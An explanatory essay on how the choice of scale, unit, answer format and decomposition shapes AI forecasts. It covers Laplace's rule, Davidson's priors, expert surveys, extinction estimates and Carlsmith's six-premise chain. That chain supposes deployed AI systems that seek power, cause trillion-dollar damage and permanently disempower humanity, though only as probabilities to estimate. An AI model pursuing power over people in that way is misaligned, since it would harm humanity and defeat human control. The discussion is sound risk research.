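Many forecasts about AI concern a quantity, such as the year a milestone arrives or the computation needed to reach it. A forecaster can express the same quantity on different scales, and an even spread of probability on one scale is usually uneven on another. The choice of scale matters most for milestones that nobody has reached, such as AGI, because forecasters have no past successes to use in correcting a poor choice.

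### Equal probability on which scale?

The principle of indifference gives every alternative equal probability. For a quantity, this usually means giving equal probability to intervals of equal length. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen illustrated a difficulty with this using a factory that makes cubes. Suppose we know only that the sides of the cubes are between 0 and 1 metre long. How likely is the next cube to have sides of half a metre or less?

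If a cube's sides can be up to one metre long, spreading probability evenly over side lengths gives a 1/2 chance that they are no longer than half a metre. A cube with half-metre sides has faces of 1/4 of a square metre, so an even spread over face areas gives 1/4. Its volume is 1/8 of a cubic metre, so an even spread over volumes gives 1/8. The event is the same each time, and we know no more about lengths than about volumes.

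Bertrand's paradox, from 1889, is an older version of the problem. It concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The answer is 1/3 if we choose the chord's endpoints uniformly around the circle, 1/2 if we choose its distance from the centre uniformly, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint uniformly over the circle's area. In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) draws on this paradox to argue that indifference is not an a priori principle of rationality.

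A forecast about AI can depend on the unit in which progress is measured. Suppose a forecaster knows only that training the first AGI will take between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations (invented figures). If they spread their probability evenly over the number of operations, they will give about a 1% chance that 10²⁸ is enough. If they spread it evenly over powers of ten, they will give 50%.

### The rule of succession

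Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating the chance of an event from a record of past trials. The rule of succession assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, p, and that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. The chance that n trials in a row all fail is then the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over all values of p, which is 1/(n + 1). Likewise, the chance that n + m trials all fail is 1/(n + m + 1). If the first n have already failed, the chance that the next m will fail too is the second figure divided by the first, and therefore

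P(success within the next m trials, after n failures) = 1 − (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) = m/(n + m + 1)

To apply this to AGI, a forecaster has to decide what counts as a trial. The inputs in this table are invented, and every row describes the same coming decade.

| What counts as one trial | Failures so far | Trials in the next decade | Chance of AGI within the decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 70 | 10 | 10/81 = 12% |
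| A tenfold increase in the compute of the largest training run | 20 | 4 | 4/25 = 16% |
| A fixed amount of research, if the next decade doubles all research so far | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000/2,001 = 50% |

A forecaster could get a much higher figure by counting each operation in the largest training run as a trial. Four more tenfold increases would make the largest run 10,000 times bigger, so almost all the trials would lie ahead and the chance of AGI would be 99.99%.

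When there have been many trials, the rule gives a probability roughly equal to the share of all trials, past and future, that fall within the forecast period. The choice between years and compute therefore matters only if the pace of compute growth is changing. In the table, compute grew by 20 factors of ten in 70 years. If it grew at the same average pace over the next decade, it would gain about 2.9 more, and the rule would give 12%, the same as counting years. The rule gives 16% when counting compute because the forecaster expects compute to grow faster than before.

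### Longer and shorter trials

Changing the length of a trial affects the forecast less than changing what the trials measure. After 70 years of failure, counting in months gives a 12.5% chance of success in the next ten years, and counting in decades gives 11%. The difference is larger when the record is short. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, a report from the research group Epoch AI, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine a region that has had no earthquakes for a decade. Two seismologists estimate the chance that the next decade will also be quiet. Ada treats the decade as one trial and gets 2/3, or 67%. Byron treats it as ten one-year trials and gets 11/21, or 52%.

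They disagree because the rule gave them different starting beliefs. Before looking at any records, Ada gave a quiet decade a probability of 1/2, while Byron gave it 1/11. Sevilla and Erdil remove the difference by dividing time into ever shorter trials. After T years without an event, the chance of no event in the next t years approaches

1/(1 + t/T)

which is 1/2 for the earthquakes. For AGI, with 70 years behind us and 10 to come, the chance of success is 10/80, or 12.5%, and using months or days doesn't change it.

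This solves the problem of trial length, but the forecaster still has to choose what to measure. The same formula gives 4/24, or 17%, when progress is measured in factors of ten in compute, and exactly 50% for a doubling of research. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule can be as aggressive as Laplace's. Their rule does badly when there was good reason to expect a long wait and the record is still short.

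### Davidson's semi-informative priors

The most thorough attempt to apply this approach to AGI is *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Davidson imagined someone who had been isolated since AI research began in 1956 and knew only how much time, research and compute had gone into AI since then, and that AGI hadn't arrived. He asked what probability this person should give to AGI by the end of 2036.

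By 2020, researchers had failed to develop AGI for 64 years, so Laplace's rule with one-year trials gives a 16/81, or 20%, chance of AGI in the next 16 years. Davidson considered this too high because the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten. The ten-year figure also depends heavily on trial length, rising from 83% with two-year trials to 99% with one-month trials.

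Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a lower first-trial probability, based on how long ambitious research usually takes. If that probability is 1/N, and the forecaster otherwise learns from failure as in Laplace's rule, the formula becomes

P(success within the next m trials, after n failures) = m/(N − 1 + n + m)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. Davidson's central choice was 1/300 per year, which gives 16/379, or 4%. Davidson based this choice partly on a comparison with 11 ambitious technologies that had taken a median of 75 years to complete. Davidson called all these arguments fairly weak.

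This approach also keeps trial length from affecting the forecast, provided the forecaster sets N by considering a fixed period. Suppose they think there was a 10% chance of AGI in the first 20 years of research. Then N − 1 is 180 if they count years and 2,160 if they count months, and both give a 6% chance of AGI by 2036.

To measure progress by research, Davidson counted each 1% increase in cumulative researcher-years as a trial. He set the first-trial probability so that counting research would give the same forecast as counting years if AI research grew at 4.3% a year, the average for US research as a whole. But the number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, so each year of AI research counts as about 2.5 years at the average rate. The 64 past years then count as 159 and the 16 future years as 40, which raises the chance to 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%. This design is sensible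 because changing the unit affects the forecast only through the field's unusually fast growth.

Compute was harder to use as a unit because Davidson had to judge how many doublings of compute were equal to one doubling of research. He settled on about five, partly because OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for an image-recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years. If spending on the largest training run reached $100 million by 2036, the chance of AGI by then was 13% assuming one doubling of compute equaled one of research, 7% assuming it took five, and 4.4% assuming it took ten.

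The table shows Davidson's estimates for AGI by 2036. The low, central and high columns also differ in their first-trial probability and growth forecasts.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting only from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Changing the unit to compute would by itself have given a central figure of about 10%. Davidson's figure was higher because he also considered how much compute the human brain and evolution had used, which raised the estimate mostly by making a later start to the count more plausible. After combining all three units and allowing for the possibility that AGI is impossible, Davidson arrived at 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%.

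The first-trial probability affected the forecast most. With progress measured in years, raising that probability from 1/1000 to 1/100 raised the forecast from 1.5% to 8.9%. The choice of unit mattered almost as much. Starting the count in 2000 instead of 1956 made little difference at the central setting, raising the forecast from 4.2% to 4.8%, but it mattered more when the first-trial probability was high.

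These figures are now out of date. Davidson deliberately left out evidence about what AI systems could do, and thought in 2021 that this evidence would lower the chance of AGI in the next few years. Assuming that AGI wouldn't arrive by 2025 cut the central estimate to 4.6%. Anyone who still gave 8% based on this model would be ignoring most of what we have learned about AI since then.

### Why a useful rule has to depend on the representation

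Halpern and Koller (2004), in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, proved that any rule giving the same answer however a forecaster describes the problem can support very few conclusions.

If we know nothing about an object and our vocabulary contains only "colourful", an even split gives a probability of 1/2 that the object is colourful. If our vocabulary instead contains "red", "blue" and "green", each of which may be true or false, there are eight combinations. Seven include at least one colour, so an even split across the combinations gives a probability of 7/8.

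Halpern and Koller consider any rule that draws conclusions from statements about probabilities. They call a rule representation independent if its conclusions still hold after every translation into another vocabulary that preserves the logical relations between events. They also assume that the rule works for outcome spaces of every finite size and for combinations of any two spaces.

Suppose we know only facts that are certain, such as "the object is not black". A representation-independent rule can then show only that the probability of an event those facts leave open is somewhere between 0 and 1. This rules out the principle of indifference, which would give a specific value such as 1/2.

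In outline, the proof starts by assuming that the rule gives "colourful" some probability α between 0 and 1. We could translate "colourful" as "red", so "red" must also have probability α, and so must "blue" and "green". But we could also translate it as "red, blue or green". If an object can have only one of these colours, that has probability 3α, which equals α only if α is 0.

People often treat two events as independent when they know of no connection between them. Halpern and Koller also prove that a rule which does this automatically can't be representation independent if it accepts basic statements about probabilities we already have, such as "this event has a probability between 20% and 40%".

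Some inference rules that go beyond logic are still representation-independent. One of them turns a probability of "at least 1/4" into "at least 1/3" and otherwise allows only the conclusions that logic requires. No forecaster would want this rule. The theorems therefore don't show that every representation-independent rule is trivial, but the nontrivial ones lack abilities a forecaster needs.

The theorems still allow forecasters to agree once they have a prior. Halpern and Koller show that if two people start with matching probabilities in different vocabularies and learn the same fact, their updated probabilities will also match. In the cube factory, someone who gives a 50% chance to sides of up to half a metre can give the same 50% to faces of up to a quarter of a square metre. The inconsistency comes from applying indifference separately to length and area.

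Halpern and Koller suggest deciding which translations should leave the answer unchanged. They would allow "colourful" to become "red, blue or green", but see no reason to allow "red" to become "sparrow". For AI forecasts, switching from years to months should clearly make no difference. Switching from years to compute may reasonably make one, because it requires a forecast of how fast compute will grow, and that forecast may be informative.

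### Ways to choose a unit

The best reason for choosing a unit is knowledge of the process that produces the outcome. If the cube factory's machine produces side lengths spread evenly between 0 and 1 metre, the answer is 1/2, and the calculations with areas and volumes are wrong. Adlam makes a similar point about waking up without knowing the time. Biological processes determine when a person wakes, so the probabilities should reflect those processes as far as possible.

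Davidson used a model of research to defend counting percentage increases. In the model, the level of AI technology, A, improves according to

rate of improvement in A = δ × number of researchers × A^φ

where δ is a constant and φ describes how earlier progress affects later progress. If φ is below 1, as evidence from other fields suggests, A is proportional to the total research so far raised to the power 1/(1 − φ). When φ is 0.5, for example, that power is 2, so 1% more research always improves A by 2.01%. If every 1% improvement in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, then so does every 1% increase in total research.

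Counting single researcher-years gives strange results by comparison. With Laplace's original 50% for the first trial, the chance of AGI by 2036 came out at 71%. If the field kept growing exponentially, 1,000 years of failure would not make a forecaster who counted this way any less confident that AGI would arrive the next year.

The model still relies on the untested assumption that every 1% improvement has the same chance of producing AGI. The chance may be higher when AI is already close to human ability. Davidson acknowledged that the assumption wasn't trivial, and suggested that future work could combine research and compute in one measure.

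Symmetry can help when the process is unknown. The physicist Edwin Jaynes applied it to Bertrand's paradox by imagining someone throwing straws at a circle from far away. The thrower can't aim precisely, so the answer shouldn't depend on the circle's exact size or position. Only an answer of 1/2 meets that condition.

Sevilla and Erdil use symmetry to choose a prior for the rate at which events occur. Someone who knows nothing about the rate should hold the same prior whether they measure time in days or years. This requires a prior density proportional to 1/rate, which gives equal weight to rates between 1 and 10 a year and rates between 10 and 100. The total weight is infinite, and for an event that has never happened, the resulting formula gives a 100% chance that it never will. Sevilla and Erdil avoid this by adding an imaginary success to the record. AGI has never happened, so symmetry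 gives a usable forecast for it only with an added assumption like this one, which has a large effect on the result.

A forecaster who can't defend one unit can use several priors and publish the range of results, which would be 12% to 50% for the invented example. But the range depends on which units they consider reasonable, and including single operations would raise its upper end to 99.99%. Davidson instead averaged the priors and reduced the weight of those that gave a higher probability of AGI arriving sooner. For example, someone who starts with equal weight on first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000 per year should have only 7% of their weight on 1/10 by 2020. Their forecast for 2036 is then 5.4%, compared with 9.5% if they keep the weights equal.

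Averaging across units doesn't entirely solve the original problem. Davidson's central estimate started with equal weight on years, research and compute, which is close to applying the principle of indifference to a list of units. If someone split compute into the largest training run and the total used by the field, and then gave every unit equal weight, compute would count for more, so the choice of weights needs its own justification.

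### When data make the choice harmless

A quick check is to calculate, for each plausible unit, what share of the total falls within the forecast period. If the shares are similar, the forecaster can use whichever unit is most convenient. The shares will be similar when the inputs have grown at similar rates and are likely to continue doing so.

A record with many successes also reduces the influence of the prior. Sevilla and Erdil estimated the chance that Chile would have no earthquake of magnitude 8 or above in the next seven and a half years. With data from only the last three such earthquakes, their rule gave 38%, and Laplace's rule with monthly trials gave 24%. With data from the last 14, going back to 1906, their rule gave 44%, and Laplace's rule with yearly trials gave 40%. The gap fell from about 14 percentage points to 5, but the comparison isn't exact because the trial length also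 changed.

More years without AGI would lower the forecast whether progress is measured in years, research or compute, so they wouldn't show which unit is right. Data from other technologies might help. If fields that expanded quickly reached their goals in fewer years than fields that expanded slowly, that would favour counting research over counting years. Davidson proposed a related test, which would apply the method to technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important and check whether the resulting probabilities matched what happened.

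## Choosing the form of the answer

After settling the event, the alternatives and the unit, a forecaster still has to choose what kind of number to ask for. A survey can ask in which year AI will have a 50% chance of matching people, or how likely AI is to match people within 20 years. It can ask for the chance of human extinction as a percentage, or as one chance in some number. A coherent person's answers would agree whichever form the survey used.

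### Fixed years or fixed probabilities

A belief about when a milestone will arrive can be written as a curve, F(t), that gives the probability that the milestone has arrived by year t. Researchers can give respondents a year and ask for the probability, or give them a probability and ask for the year. Either way, each answer is a point on the same curve.

In their surveys of AI researchers, Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent to one of two question formats, which the respondent kept for the whole survey. Half gave the probability that a milestone would arrive within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The other half gave the number of years until that probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

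In 2023, people asked to name the year for a given probability put a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task at 2040. People asked for the probability by a given year put it at 2057. Fixing the years also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. Both groups were asked about the same event, unlike in the comparison of tasks with occupations, so the format must have caused the gap. Its exact size depends partly on the curves that Grace and colleagues fitted to the answers, which Adamczewski has since reanalysed.

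The published date of 2047 combines both formats, so it depends partly on the decision to give each format to half the sample. The 17-year gap between formats is also larger than the 13-year drop in the published date between 2022 and 2023. However, the format does not explain that drop, because even the fixed-years group's 34 years was shorter than the 37 years for both groups combined in 2022, and the drop was statistically significant among people given fixed probabilities.

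The survey also asked a third, less direct question. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. An area that had covered a third of the distance in ten years, for example, would cover the rest in another 20 at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years. This is close to the fixed-probabilities answer, but it concerns single areas of AI, which should reach human level sooner than AI as a whole.

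The pull towards an even split doesn't explain the gap. If people treat each fixed year as a yes-or-no question, the pull is towards 50%, which doesn't change the year to which they give 50%. If they instead think of the four periods that 10, 20 and 50 years mark out, an even split puts the 50% point at 20 years, so the pull could move it from 17 years to 20 at most, well short of 34.

A more likely explanation is that people take hints from the numbers in the question. "Within 50 years" suggests the milestone might be that far off, while asking for the year with a 90% chance suggests it will almost certainly arrive. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* notes that people also tend to avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1. They can do this when the question fixes the years, for example by answering 70% for the most distant one, but not when it asks for the year with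 a 90% chance.

### A survey in which the gap disappeared

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) used the same two formats for a different question in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. In May 2024, they asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning the ability to perceive and feel from a single point of view. The table shows the median answers.

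| Question | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that such a system exists in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Probability by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Probability by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year with a 10% chance | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year with a 50% chance | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year with a 90% chance | 2100 | 2075 |

Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, compared the median dates that the curves implied, and found no significant difference between the formats (p = 0.882). A p-value that high means the fitted dates ranked almost equally in the two groups, so a small sample does not obviously explain the result.

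The raw answers do differ between the two formats, in the same direction as in the AI Impacts surveys. Researchers gave a 70% chance by 2100 when asked about fixed dates, but said 2100 when asked for the year with a 90% chance. The public gave a 60% chance by 2100 when asked about fixed dates, but said 2075 when asked for the year with a 90% chance.

Part of this difference probably comes from people who think AI may never have subjective experience. Dreksler and colleagues point out that the fixed-probabilities format had no option for "never", which may have made its dates too early. When they asked separately for the chance of "never", the median answer was 10% among researchers and 25% among the public. At least half the public therefore gave at most a 75% chance that it will ever happen, so they couldn't coherently name a year by which the chance reaches 90%.

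Many of these people may have answered as if the question were "assuming it happens at all, when?" For someone who gives "never" a 25% chance, a 90% chance on that assumption is a 67.5% chance overall (0.9 × 0.75). For someone who gives "never" 10%, the overall chance is 81%. If we treat the medians as one person's answers, this correction narrows the gap in researchers' forecasts for 2100 from 20 percentage points to 11. The correction is rough, but it shows that a missing option can explain much of what one might attribute to anchoring.

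It is less clear why the fitted medians agreed here and not in the AI Impacts surveys. One reason may be the method of comparison. Grace and colleagues averaged people's curves, so a minority who give low probabilities even for distant years can delay the average date a great deal. A comparison of ranks, which Dreksler and colleagues used, gives such people no more influence than anyone else whose date is later than the middle. The fixed dates also reached 76 years ahead instead of 50, and the median answers to the fixed-probabilities questions were nearly all round calendar years, which may have drawn people in both formats towards the same points. Running both analyses on both sets of answers would show whether the results differ because people answered differently or because their answers were analysed differently.

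### Which timing format to use

Nobody knows which format gives more accurate dates for human-level AI, since it hasn't arrived. Forecasts that resolve quickly offer some evidence about the formats in general. For *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,147 people online to forecast quantities such as the exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble. In one format, people divided 100% probability among five ranges of values. In the other, they named the values that matched fixed probabilities of 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%.

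Fixed probabilities were better for identifying good forecasters. The correlation between people's accuracy in the first and fifth surveys was 0.58 with fixed probabilities and 0.26 with fixed ranges. Zhu and colleagues recommend fixed probabilities especially to organisers who want to spot talented forecasters. But some respondents misunderstood the format and gave values that fell as the probability rose, which is impossible.

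A format can be reliable in this sense without being more accurate, because reliability reflects stable differences between people, who could all still be wrong in the same direction. Zhu and colleagues also scored the two formats by different rules. In their simulations, the scores for fixed ranges bunched together when the outcome was unsurprising, which would hide differences in skill. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the scoring rules.

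A more basic obstacle to applying this result to AI is that an AI milestone may never arrive, whereas the exchange rate will certainly have some value on the chosen day. A survey that uses fixed probabilities for a milestone should therefore first ask for the chance that it never arrives, and accept "no such year" as an answer.

### Five percent, or one in 15 million

In AI forecasting, answer format has the largest effect on estimates of human extinction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters estimated threats to humanity and tried to change each other's minds. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion moved neither side much. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, who answered in percentages.

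People from the same sample then answered a new form of the question, filling in X to give a "1-in-X" chance of, for instance, human extinction by 2100. Ten examples of known probabilities appeared beside the question, including tails on a coin flip (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

| Median estimate for 2100 | Extinction from any cause | Extinction caused by AI |
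|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, in percent | 1% | 0.38% |
| Domain experts, in percent | 6% | 3% |
| Public, in percent | 5% | 2% |
| Public, as 1 in X, with examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The public's estimate fell by a factor of 750,000 for extinction from any cause and 600,000 for extinction caused by AI. Ezra Karger discusses the result in *#200*, a podcast interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). When he first saw the public's percentages, he thought they were between the superforecasters' and the experts', so perhaps the institute could have just asked random people on the internet.

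The choice of scale may account for some of the change. On a scale from 0% to 100%, chances below 1% take up a hundredth of the length. On a "1 in X" scale where X runs from 1 to 10 billion, they take up eight tenths of the length if people think of X in powers of ten. A person who means "extremely unlikely, but possible" may write 1% on the percentage scale because it is the smallest whole number above zero. When Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans about the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, the most common answer was about 1%, although the median was around 15%.

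The examples may matter at least as much as the format. The follow-up can't separate the two effects, because it changed the format and added the examples at the same time. It was also the second time that these people had considered the question. The institute later removed the rarest examples, and several people then chose the lowest probability still on the list, so the examples clearly affected their answers. Karger says these people may be badly calibrated, or may just be trying to say that the risk is very low.

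Readers disagreed about the cause in the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. One argued that the format alone would have a large effect, since people see percentages in election forecasts and odds in lotteries. Another expected the examples to matter more and proposed a test in which one group would see the rare examples as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and a second group would see odds with only common examples, such as 1 in 6 for a die roll. Tiny probabilities from the first group would suggest that the rare examples are responsible, while tiny probabilities from the second would suggest that the odds format is. Adding groups without examples, in both formats, would show how large each effect is by itself.

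The smaller numbers shouldn't be treated as the public's real opinion. The institute's survey of college graduates also asked for the year in which humanity will go extinct, and the median answer was 2500. If the risk were the same every year, a 50% chance by 2500 would mean about an 11% chance by 2100, which is roughly in line with the 5% and about 1.6 million times the 1 in 15 million. The risk needn't be constant, but for 1 in 15 million to be consistent with 2500, it would have to stay almost at zero for the rest of this century and then rise enormously. More likely, many respondents have no stable number in mind, only a sense that extinction is unlikely soon but not so unlikely eventually.

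### Whether experts are less affected

The format probably affects experts and superforecasters less than the public. Many experts had views on these risks before the tournament, and superforecasters have a lot of practice with probabilities. An employee of the institute made this argument in the comments, speaking personally. A critic replied that the public's estimates changed by a factor of 750,000, so a much smaller effect could still be large. If the format changed superforecasters' estimates by a factor of only 1,000, their published figures would still mean very little.

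By September 2024, when the interview with Karger came out, the institute had not tried the 1-in-X question on either group. The indirect evidence is mixed. The median superforecaster gave AI extinction a 0.38% chance, so at least half of them were willing to go below 1% on a percentage scale. The experts' median was 3%, which doesn't show that most of them would do the same. In the survey on subjective experience, researchers' raw answers differed less between formats than the public's did, though the public's higher probability of "never" may explain this.

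The AI Impacts surveys give reason to be cautious about relying on expertise, because changing the answer format doubled the median time respondents expected it to take to reach human-level AI. But the respondents are experts in AI rather than forecasting, so superforecasters might do better.

Forecasters with a good record on other questions may still be sensitive to the format of the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing near term accuracy in the existential risk persuasion tournament* covers 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. Each question was asked in only one format, so the tournament didn't test whether a different format would have changed their forecasts.

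### Eliciting very small probabilities

Ordinary scoring gives forecasters little reason to get small probabilities right. Under a squared-error rule, someone who gives 1% to an event that doesn't happen receives a penalty of 0.0001, and someone who gives one in a million receives almost none. Answering 1% on a hundred such questions adds up to the same penalty as answering 10% on one. If the true chances are one in a million, almost none of the events will happen, so the outcomes won't show whose forecast was closer.

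Karger proposes testing formats on risks with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning, bee stings or falling fridges. Researchers can ask the same question in several ways, see which gives the most accurate answers, and use that format for risks whose frequency nobody can check. Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment of this kind in 2024. Some formats were producing more accurate answers than others after a few hundred people had given forecasts, but Rodriguez and Harris quote Karger as saying that the team didn't yet know what worked well.

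Such a test could easily favour the wrong format. If every event in it is rare, showing people rare examples will improve their accuracy just by lowering all their answers. The same examples would make them less accurate about an event with a 5% chance. Atanasov's experiment includes events of moderate probability as well as rare ones, so it should reveal when a format works only by lowering every answer. It still can't show which examples belong beside a question about AI. Lightning is a sensible comparison for bee stings because both kill a small, known number of people every year, but anyone who chooses it as a comparison for extinction caused by AI has already assumed that the risk is small.

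Until better evidence arrives, a survey can at least show people their answers in the other format. Someone who writes 2% for extinction caused by AI could see that this is 1 in 50, or 6,000 times the lifetime risk of dying from lightning. Someone who writes 1 in 30 million could see that this is a third of a random newborn's chance of becoming president. The survey should then let both people revise their answers. It should also record the original answers, since the size of the revision indicates how firmly they held the first number.

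## Splitting a forecast into steps or paths

The probability of an AI catastrophe is hard to estimate directly, so many forecasters calculate it from judgments about smaller questions. Some describe a chain of steps that must all happen, while others list separate paths to the outcome, any of which would be enough.

For a chain, the forecaster multiplies conditional probabilities:

P(all n steps) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(step n, given all earlier steps)

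For two paths, A and B, the forecaster adds the probabilities and subtracts the overlap:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Both formulas follow from the rules of probability, so a coherent forecaster gets the same probability from either formula as from a direct estimate. A chain can also be read as a list of paths to the opposite outcome. If a catastrophe requires six steps, the failure of any one of them is a path to avoiding it.

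### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, contains the best-known chain in this field. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring significant power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power over people would achieve. Joseph Carlsmith calls these APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). The table shows his premises leading to an existential catastrophe (the destruction of humanity's long-term potential) by 2070, along with the probabilities superforecasters gave for the same premises two years later.

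| Premise, assuming the earlier ones hold | Carlsmith, 2021 | Product so far | Superforecasters, 2023 | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
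| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Small changes to the probabilities of the premises can greatly change the final probability. If Carlsmith had given each of the first five premises ten points more and been certain of the sixth, the result would have been 12.7%. Taking ten points off all six gives 1.6%. These results differ by a factor of eight, though few people could defend 65% against 55% or 75% on a question like the first premise. Carlsmith found that plausible low and high figures for the premises gave results from about 1% to 40%, and that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

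In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising the total to over 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. Doubling the probability of the fifth premise to 80% would alone be enough to do that. He wrote in his replies to one reviewer that he had been thinking about revising that premise, because a world in which AI does a trillion dollars of damage may well be one in which it can disempower humanity.

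### What other people put in the same chain

In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith reports the superforecasters' answers, which the company Good Judgment collected. The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, and the product of their probabilities for these is twice as high as his. They were more optimistic about the last three, for which their product is about 50 times lower than his. Part of this gap is a disagreement about values, since Carlsmith regards the sixth premise as largely a matter of philosophy. Replacing the superforecasters' 40% for that premise with his 95% would more than double their result.

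The superforecasters' median for the whole argument was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the premises. Taking medians can produce such a gap even if no forecaster makes a mistake. Suppose three people judge two premises. The first answers 90% and 10%, the second 10% and 90%, and the third 10% for both. The median for each premise is 10%, so the product of the medians is 1%. But multiplying each person's own answers gives 9%, 9% and 1%, and the median of those is 9%.

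Twelve individual reviewers also gave overall probabilities, ranging from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation). Half of them gave 2% or less. Two of these reviewers reached 2% from very different estimates for the steps. The philosopher David Wallace gave APS systems only a 10% chance by 2070, but thought a trillion dollars of damage was 95% likely if the earlier premises held. An anonymous reviewer gave APS systems a 90% chance by 2070, and that much damage on the same condition a 10% chance.

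The chain is useful here even if nobody trusts the total. AI has since advanced much faster than most people expected, which bears mainly on the first premise. If Wallace raised his probability for that premise to 90% and left the others alone, his total would rise to about 15%, while the anonymous reviewer's probability for it could hardly rise. Someone who saw only that both totals were 2% would have expected the same news to affect both forecasts equally.

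### The multiple-stage objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, calls this way of estimating probabilities the multiple-stage fallacy. He describes three errors. People multiply the stages' probabilities without properly assuming, for each stage, that the earlier ones have happened. They forget that an outcome can happen without some of the listed stages. They also prefer middling probabilities, so listing enough stages can make any outcome look unlikely.

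Yudkowsky's main example is a forecast that the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages on Donald Trump's way to the Republican presidential nomination and gave him a 50% chance of passing each, which multiplies to about a 2% chance of winning the nomination. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave 74%. One upset, chosen after the fact, is weak evidence against a method. Traders in those markets also had months of news that Silver didn't, but much of that news was Trump's success in the earlier stages, which a conditional probability is supposed to take into account.

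In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares applied the objection to Carlsmith's chain. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain by giving each of n steps a probability of about 50% will get a forecast near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's 5% is between those figures, and Soares worried that the number of steps had produced it.

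The earlier weighted average shows how this works for someone who is pulled only part of the way towards one half. In the table, the steps are equally likely and the pull has a strength of 0.3, so a belief of 90% in a step becomes 78%.

| Number of steps | Result if the forecaster says 50% every time | Result if they believe the outcome is 53% likely | Result if they believe it is 1% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
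| 1 (direct estimate) | 50% | 52% | 16% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 37% | 2.7% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 23% | 1.1% |

As Soares and Yudkowsky say, each extra step moves the answer further from the forecaster's belief when the outcome is likely. When the outcome is very unlikely, the direct estimate is the furthest of the three from that belief, and the long chain's answer is close to it. So we can't use a fall in the total as steps are added to decide which figure to trust, unless we already have some idea whether the outcome is likely.

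A forecaster with no pull towards middling probabilities can still go wrong by failing to update on earlier steps. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of world. In a careless world, each of six steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance, and in a careful one, each has a 20% chance. Before any step has happened, each has a 55% chance, and multiplying 55% by itself six times gives 2.8%. The true figure is 27%, because a careless world has a 53% chance of going through all six steps. The correct conditional probabilities are 55%, 77%, 87%, 89%, 90% and 90%. They rise because each step that happens is evidence that the world is careless. A forecaster who thinks 90% is overconfident for the last few steps will therefore put the chance of catastrophe much too low.

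### Replies to the objection

Yudkowsky also criticized the blogger Jeff Kaufman's step-by-step estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death, will lead to their revival. Kaufman replied in a post called *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that his probabilities were conditional on the earlier steps, and that he had left out other routes because one seemed far likelier than the rest. He wanted to see more examples of the method in use before anyone called it a fallacy.

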